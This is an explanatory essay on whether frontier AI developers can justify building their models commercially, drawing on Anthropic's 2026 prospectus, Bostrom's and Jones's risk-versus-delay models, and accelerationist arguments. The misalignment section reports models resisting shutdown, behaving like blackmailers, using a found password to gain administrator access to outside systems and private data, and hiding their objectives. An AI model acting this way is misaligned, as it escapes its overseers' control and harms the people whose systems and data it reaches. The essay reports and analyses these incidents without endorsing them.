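# Moral justifications for building frontier AI as a business

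## What frontier AI companies do and what needs justifying

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains them. Several frontier developers sell these models while warning that later versions could be catastrophic for all of humanity. People inside and outside the companies disagree about whether anything could justify doing both.

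US law requires a company selling shares to the public for the first time to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of October 26, 2026. It gave its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but it also reported concerns, some of them "within our organization", that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

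The significance of that warning is debatable. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Many of these risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff. Anthropic also hedged the sentence about humanity, attributing the concerns to unnamed employees, researchers and regulators and limiting the danger to cases where developers build and run advanced systems without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down. It could equally be overstating the danger, since lawyers put remote possibilities into a prospectus so that shareholders cannot sue over them later.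 Statements outside the legal text are better evidence of what the company's leaders believe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, concedes that the company occupies "a peculiar position" and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in a similar position. In May 2023 their leaders, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war,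 and all three companies have continued to build frontier AI.

### The business of a frontier developer

A frontier AI developer raises money from investors and spends much of it on computing power, either buying chips or renting them from cloud companies. It uses this computing power to train a model. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes the model to carry out tasks and follow instructions. After testing the model, the developer sells subscriptions to individuals and charges businesses by usage. The revenue, and the investment it attracts, pay for the next, larger model.

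According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's accounts, the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its public share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), though Mowshowitz puts the figure nearer $800 billion. The lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the plan works only if sales keep climbing steeply, as they did that quarter, when revenue rose 45%. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and a developer with such obligations cannot easily stop selling better models while safety research catches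 up. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty to investors, telling them that its success depends in large part on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

As of late 2026, Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and several of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Smaller laboratories, such as Mistral in France, also train general-purpose models.

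The large Western companies' public promises sound alike. The lawyer Felstead (2025) collected several in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. For instance, Google DeepMind is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", and Microsoft is committed to systems "worthy of trust". Felstead comments that, whatever they have promised, these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

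### How the companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose machine intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, partly because they did not want Google to control the technology alone.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out its principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the passages that Felstead quotes, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company would consider it fulfilled even if others achieved this with its help. OpenAI also feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned,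 safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise implies that OpenAI's place in the race has no value in itself. It also leaves OpenAI to decide whether any rival qualifies.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such powerful technology. Some also said that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced xAI that July.

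People who distrusted an existing developer have thus repeatedly responded by starting another one. This increased the number of developers at the frontier, whatever its effect on safety.

### The harms at issue

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. This has partly begun at Anthropic, which told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails at it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legal speed limits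 to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The prospectus gives several possible causes, including errors in how developers specify a system's objective and "self-preserving behaviors". Mills found milder forms of misalignment already recorded in the prospectus. AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown. Four Anthropic models also gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that these four had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. If so, the incidents are stronger evidence of weak containment than of hidden aims. But the company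 warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure alignment.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The fear is that AI systems will take over AI research and improve faster than people can check them. One or more of the resulting systems could then be both misaligned and superintelligent, so that nobody could correct it or switch it off, and its goals would prevail over human ones. Each step is uncertain, but a person who thinks the whole sequence unlikely can still consider it far too likely for a commercial product. Money could not repair the damage, and Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

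Some harms require no misalignment, so a developer that solved misalignment would still have to answer for them. Misuse is the clearest case. Anthropic stated that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Felstead adds labour market disruption, which would result from AI working as its makers hoped. A developer could also concentrate power simply by outcompeting its rivals, and Anthropic listed the concentration of power and wealth, within and between countries, among its risks. Altman has argued that AI should reach many hands rather than stay under the control of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Wide distribution helps against concentrated power but can make misuse easier.

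### Three questions that run together

Building frontier AI as a business raises three moral questions: whether anyone may build it, whether a particular company may build it, and whether that company may do so for profit. People arguing about the industry often treat these as one question, and so mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

The first question is whether a treaty that could bind every developer in the world should let development continue. The answer depends on how large the benefits and dangers are, and on whether anyone knows how to build the technology safely. Amodei objects to thinking of the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so one must ask how to build it as well as whether to. He is right that the risk can change, and nobody should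 treat a figure like 10% to 25% as fixed. But his argument doesn't settle whether the treaty should allow development, because a risk that ideal developers could make very small may remain large with the developers the world actually has.

The second question takes the conduct of everyone else as given. Someone can answer yes to it and no to the first because the race is a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off if all held back, but each believes it is in its interest to press on. A person who would vote for a worldwide stop might still found a careful laboratory if there is no such vote. Anthropic's bet has this form. Amodei claims that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. As an invented example, if the chance of catastrophe were 12% without the company and 10% with it, the company would have done a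 great deal of good, even though the race it joined would still be very dangerous.

Conversely, one can accept frontier AI in general but think a particular developer is unfit to build it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows regard Anthropic as the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If they are right, the invented numbers should be reversed. Nobody has measured the difference Anthropic makes, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly.

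Even if the answer to both questions is yes, building frontier AI for profit still needs justifying, since governments and nonprofits can also build it, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This argument treats profit as a means, and it fails if the research could go ahead without the sales, or if the need for sales changes what the company is willing to do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is one attempt to guard against the second failure.

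Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. The last two bear on whether anyone should build AI, and the first bears mainly on whether developers in democracies should hold back if others don't. None of the three addresses whether developers should build AI for profit. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his case does not depend only on what rivals do.

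### Permission, duty and excuse

Justifications also differ in whether they are meant to show that an act is permitted, meaning that doing it isn't wrong, or required, meaning that not doing it would be wrong. A wrong act can still be excusable if someone does it under duress or through a reasonable mistake, and so deserves little blame. For example, a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, while one who speeds because the speedometer has failed has only an excuse, and the police should still stop that driver.

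Defenders of the industry use all of these. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often claim a duty to build. Anthropic's bet, if its premises hold, supports a permission to build. To establish a duty, one would have to show that the same people and money could not reduce the risk better in some other way, such as safety research without a product to sell. The complaint that competition leaves a company no choice is at most an excuse, and it gives governments a reason to change the conditions of competition.

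Several moral ideas recur in these arguments. Judging an act by its expected consequences means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, as in the calculation above with invented percentages. Rights are claims that each person holds against certain kinds of treatment, and they can forbid an act even when it would produce a better total. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others also commit. Employees and investors can be complicit as well as companies, perhaps even when the wrong would have happened without them.

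Consent is the agreement of the person affected, and it can make an otherwise wrongful risk acceptable. A prospectus is meant to secure a form of consent from investors. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist who spoke to Ortutay, praised the disclosure rules for letting people understand the risks before they invest. An investor who dislikes what Anthropic disclosed can decline to buy the shares, but would still face the risk to humanity described in the warning, as would everyone else.

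## The benefits of AI and the cost of delay

People exposed to this risk may ask what could make it worthwhile. The usual answer is that AI could save their lives, or the lives of people they love. The argument has four steps:

1. Disease, ageing and poverty cause enormous suffering, and about 62 million people die each year.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could prevent much of this suffering and many of these deaths.
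3. If the technology arrives a year later, people whom it would have helped suffer and die in the meantime.
4. Delay therefore has a cost, and anyone who proposes it should show that it buys something worth more.

The argument shows only that holding back from building frontier AI needs a justification too, not that building it is right. Some accelerationists go further and treat delay as a form of killing, but a person can accept all four steps of the argument without agreeing to that. How much the argument supports depends on how much good AI would do and what people would gain by waiting.

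### What developers promise

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

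Amodei bases this prediction on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that with far more ingenuity available, discoveries could come ten times as often.

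Amodei also lists limits on how much intelligence can speed up research. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some of the necessary data doesn't exist. He argues that trials could go faster, because regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months and researchers could test many drugs in parallel. This argument is more convincing for infections than for ageing, which takes decades to observe. He accepts that doubling the human lifespan may depend on finding reliable early markers of ageing, so that researchers don't have to wait to see how long people live.

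In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects "enormous" gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity. He suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. But he proposes solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The benefits he describes come from systems that do what people want, so they are no reason to release a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

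Both men run companies that gain when the public believes such forecasts. Amodei wrote that he had said little about the benefits partly because AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". Their interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted developers to slow down, though he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

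### What AI has delivered so far

The measured benefits of AI are real but much smaller than the promised ones. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists using AI found 29% more breast cancers than those without it and had 44% less reading to do. The same year, Insilico Medicine reported a trial in 71 patients of a drug it had designed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity, while patients on a placebo lost some. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug extends lives.

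These advances came from specialized AI, not general-purpose frontier models. AlphaFold, which Amodei cites as a revolutionary breakthrough and which won its creators a Nobel Prize, is also a specialized system, built by Google DeepMind to predict the shapes of proteins. The best evidence that AI benefits medicine therefore gives weaker support to building frontier AI.

In science more widely, Altman says scientists have told him that AI has made them two or three times as productive. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason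 not to rely on self-reports.

There is better evidence that AI speeds up work done entirely on computers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that models which could hardly program four years earlier now write most of the software at the leading AI companies, and have made similar gains in mathematics, physics and biology. But researchers still have to wait for cells to grow, even when they use a model that has learned a great deal of biology.

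AI's effect on education depends on how schools use it. In 2025, World Bank researchers found that a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which teachers guided pupils' use of a chatbot, raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. In Turkey, high-school students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than their classmates after researchers took the chatbot away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

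The gains in ordinary work also looked small at first. Economists who surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and checked their pay records found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, with no detectable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Amodei's forecast concerns much more capable systems, so none of this refutes it. But the case for a compressed century of medicine still rests on reasoning about the future, and no comparable results support it yet.

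### A worked example

Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and only the lives of people now living count. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%, so a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay also made AI less likely to kill everyone, each percentage-point reduction in that risk would save 82 million lives on average. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.076 points.

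The threshold should be lower than this, because delay causes extra deaths only if AI would have gone well; otherwise the same people would have died anyway. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the threshold is roughly 0.76 × (1 − *p*). Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, which gives a threshold between 0.68 and 0.57 points.

The case for delay depends on how much it would lower the risk. On this calculation, someone who thinks a year's work would cut the risk from 5% to 3% has a strong reason to wait, while someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks waiting won't change it has none. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. If two years cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the delay would save about 410 million lives on average and lose at most 124 million. His own beliefs about AI's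 benefits and dangers therefore favour slowing down, provided that others slow down as well.

The example leaves out a good deal:

- It ignores illness and poverty that don't kill, which make delay more costly.
- It counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. If AI cured diseases without greatly extending life, an average death from delay would cost fewer years than an average death from extinction, and the threshold would be lower.
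- It has the benefits arrive everywhere at once, though some people would never receive them.
- It leaves out disasters in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which strengthen the case for waiting.
- It also leaves out other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, that good AI might help to prevent. These strengthen the case for speed.

The biggest omission is everyone not yet born.

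### Who counts

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity's descendants settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion potential lives lost. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives that extinction would. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

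Bostrom's conclusion applied to utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being and who count possible future lives as fully as present ones. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and someone who will never exist loses nothing by not existing. Those who hold this view often apply it to people alive now. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a utilitarian who holds it should care more about speed, since people alive today benefit from advanced technology only if it comes before they die.

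Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this thought out. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them later. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would keep the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

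(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The startling figure of 97% comes from a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best wait in his basic model is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

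where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all. As in the worked example, waiting pays for as long as each year lowers the risk by more than it costs in deaths. Some of the waits calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

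| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly reduction is proportional to the remaining risk, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% after one year. Long waits make sense when the danger is great and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little.

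The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But 2.5% of the world's population is about 205 million people, more than three times the number who die in a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate of 0.76% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The right figure is somewhere in between, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

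The best time to build in Bostrom's model also depends on how much people value future years and how good life after superintelligence would be. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours building at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, building at once is best again. The results are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

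In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only living people and reduces their interests to the length and quality of their own lives. Many people care what happens to humanity after them. Haggstrom also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but people do turn down gambles that would benefit them on average. Bostrom himself remarks that few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When Bostrom allows for this kind of caution, the best delays in his analysis become somewhat longer.

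Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future generations for later work and that his calculations don't by themselves support any policy. Anyone who cites his 2026 paper as a complete case for speed is therefore leaving out his earlier argument. In defence of considering only people alive today, governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But they do spend money on protecting people's grandchildren, so most societies don't consider only the living either.

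### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how large an extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the tradeoff works.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a 10% gain justifies the risk. As people get richer, however, life becomes more valuable compared with extra spending, and they should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the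 start, which is more than the 10% gain, so it would be best never to begin.

An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and how soon people should stop using the AI depends on how much less. If each doubling of consumption does the same amount of good, however rich people already are, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If returns diminish more steeply, as economists often assume, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

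Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with all the risk coming at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the table, γ measures how steeply returns diminish, and a singularity means consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| Diminishing returns | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
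|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Steep (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Steeper (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the benefit of extra consumption diminishes steeply, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do anyone. Longer lives change the result far more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that this benefit is "in the same units" as the risk, since both concern how long people live.

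If the risk in this model were Amodei's 10% to 25%, it would be too high to accept for growth alone when γ is 2 or 3, but acceptable if AI also doubled life expectancy. The moral case for accepting the risk of AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. It also depends on the most speculative part of the forecast, because curing particular diseases would not halve the death rate for everyone.

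Jones's results for future generations differ from Bostrom's 2003 results because the two compare different choices. In Jones's model, people either adopt AI now or live without it forever. Giving the future more weight then lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. Bostrom compared earlier technology with later technology, and a world that waits for safer AI still gets the longer lives. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further, and only then to apply calculations like his.

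Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses that improve safety. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Whether the benefits need frontier AI

Specialized systems might provide many of the medical benefits with much less danger. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot run a company or attack a computer network. People could also keep using existing models if development slowed.

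Amodei answers that tools for analysing data would not produce the progress he has in mind. He wants AI to do the whole job of a biologist, including inventing methods, choosing experiments and directing people or laboratory robots. That requires something close to general intelligence. But a system could be a very good biologist without being the best possible AI researcher or hacker, and Amodei doesn't estimate how much of the benefit would remain if developers stopped at such a system.

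Even partial success with safer tools would reduce the risk of waiting. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at less risk than a ten-year wait carries now. He doubts that such medicine will come quickly, since trials and worldwide distribution take time. But these obstacles would also slow medicines designed by a superintelligence, and his basic model assumes that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence arrives.

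### Whether delay makes AI safer

The case for waiting depends on the extra time reducing the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he says current models are a "gold mine" of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails.

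Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires a lot of self-control from companies just when their product has become most valuable, and Bostrom warns that a leading developer may be only months ahead of its rivals.

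Delay can also add to the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which grows month by month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower progress means the world spends longer with each dangerous model, and it does nothing by itself to make the next training run safer. Slowing down helps when researchers use the time to learn how to reduce both risks. A badly designed pause could also push development towards less careful developers, or let better chips accumulate so that progress jumps when it resumes.

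Concern for future generations also doesn't justify waiting forever, because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. These are good objections to waiting idly or indefinitely, but they are weaker against a delay with a definite programme of research. The main uncertainty in that case is how fast the research would lower the risk, which nobody has measured.

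### Who receives the benefits

A pace of AI development that is good for people on average can still be bad for some of them. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from faster development, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy child has more reason to wait for safer technology. Jones similarly finds that poor people could rationally take larger risks for higher living standards, because extra consumption benefits them more.

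This holds for the poor only if the benefits reach them. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many existing treatments have not reached everyone who needs them. Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce such inequality than that it can invent cures, and he says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if the rich world advanced while poor countries gained little. Altman's aim of spreading superintelligence widely is sensible, but no company can build clinics or train nurses in every country by making its model cheaper.

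In the worked example, a person AI would never help loses nothing by delay and so should wait for any reduction in the risk. If most of the early benefits went to a rich tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths would face the same chance of extinction in return for very little. Charging rich customers more to fund treatment elsewhere would increase the majority's share of the benefits, as would public spending on hospitals and vaccines. A developer that justifies its risks by the lives AI will save therefore has to explain how the cures will reach people who cannot pay for them.

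## The accelerationist case for building faster

Amodei and Bostrom both count the deaths that delay would cause but still find reasons to wait. Accelerationists draw the opposite conclusion, and many of them regard speeding up AI as a moral duty. If they are right, the burden of justification shifts from frontier developers who race to the people trying to slow them down.

The best-known accelerationist text, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats the manifesto as an example of free-market fundamentalism that serves venture capital and sees democratic government as an obstacle. Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in AI developers including Mistral and xAI, so he stands to gain if governments leave AI companies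 alone, but his arguments could still be good.

### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

Andreessen writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that any slowdown will cause deaths, and that blocking AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Most people think killing is much worse than failing to save. Someone who spends $5,000 on a holiday might have saved a life by giving it to a malaria charity, but nobody calls the holiday murder. If every failure to save were murder, investors would commit murder whenever they backed a video game instead of a vaccine. A company that declines to build frontier AI is therefore not a murderer, even if its AI would have saved people.

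But Andreessen is mainly accusing people who stop others from building, and this charge is harder to dismiss. A bystander who holds back a swimmer on the way to a drowning child does more than fail to help. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a firefighter leaves a safety net under a burning building, and an enemy of the man trapped inside takes it away as the man jumps. The enemy kills him, even though the fire made him jump. A government that blocked a finished cure out of spite would be doing something similar.

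Laws that slow frontier AI are different. The people who pass them don't want anyone to die, and murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it. Nobody knows whether the next model would produce a cure. Most importantly, this rescue endangers other people. Philippa Foot, another philosopher, imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. A police officer who stopped that driver would not have murdered the five.

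Foot's example is too harsh on AI developers, because her driver is certain to kill someone and AI developers are not certain to. Ambulances speed through traffic, and societies accept the small extra danger to pedestrians. But the law restricts who may drive an ambulance and how, and it would not allow someone to drive one if they thought there was a 10% chance of killing everyone in town.

Some philosophers reject the moral distinction between killing and letting die. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who finds his cousin already drowning and, for the same reason, does nothing. The second man seems as bad as the first. This helps Andreessen less than it appears to, since both men want the child dead. And if killing and letting die are morally equal, the deaths AI might cause count as much as the deaths it might prevent. On the earlier arithmetic,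 a year's delay then saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

People who want development to stop make the opposite accusation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes building something that might kill everyone as "Deontologically Evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule as well as being a bad bet. The ordinary distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them supports this charge better than Andreessen's, because a developer whose AI killed people would have helped to cause their deaths.

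### The argument from physics and evolution

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement founded by Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer chip company and writes as "Beff Jezos". Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, derive it from thermodynamics, the physics of energy and heat. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture usable energy and disperse it as heat.
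2. Living things do this, so evolution favours the organisms that do it best. Intelligence helps them find more energy.
3. Companies and states compete for resources as organisms do. Capitalism directs resources to the most useful of them, and so is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Competition works by selecting among different approaches, and central control leaves fewer to select from.
5. People should therefore help the process along by building more intelligent systems, and should regulate them as little as possible.

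Jezos and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe".

The first step overstates the physics. It draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organizes itself, and on a theorem that compares a process with the same process running backwards:

(chance of running forwards) / (chance of running backwards) = e^(*D*/*kT*)

Here *D* is the energy the process disperses, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The more energy a process disperses, the less likely it is to reverse, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the likelihood of different futures also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them, so the one that disperses more energy is not necessarily more likely. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast things happen, which makes it an odd basis for an argument about speed. A diamond at room temperature tends to turn into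 graphite, but it can remain a diamond for billions of years.

The fourth step relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. But fitness here means only success in reproducing or growing. Suppose half the AI market belongs to companies that skip safety tests and grow by 10% a year, and half to careful companies that don't grow at all. After ten years, the careless companies have 72% of the market. Average growth has risen from 5% to 7.2%, as the theorem predicts, but the industry has become more dangerous because more of it skips safety tests.

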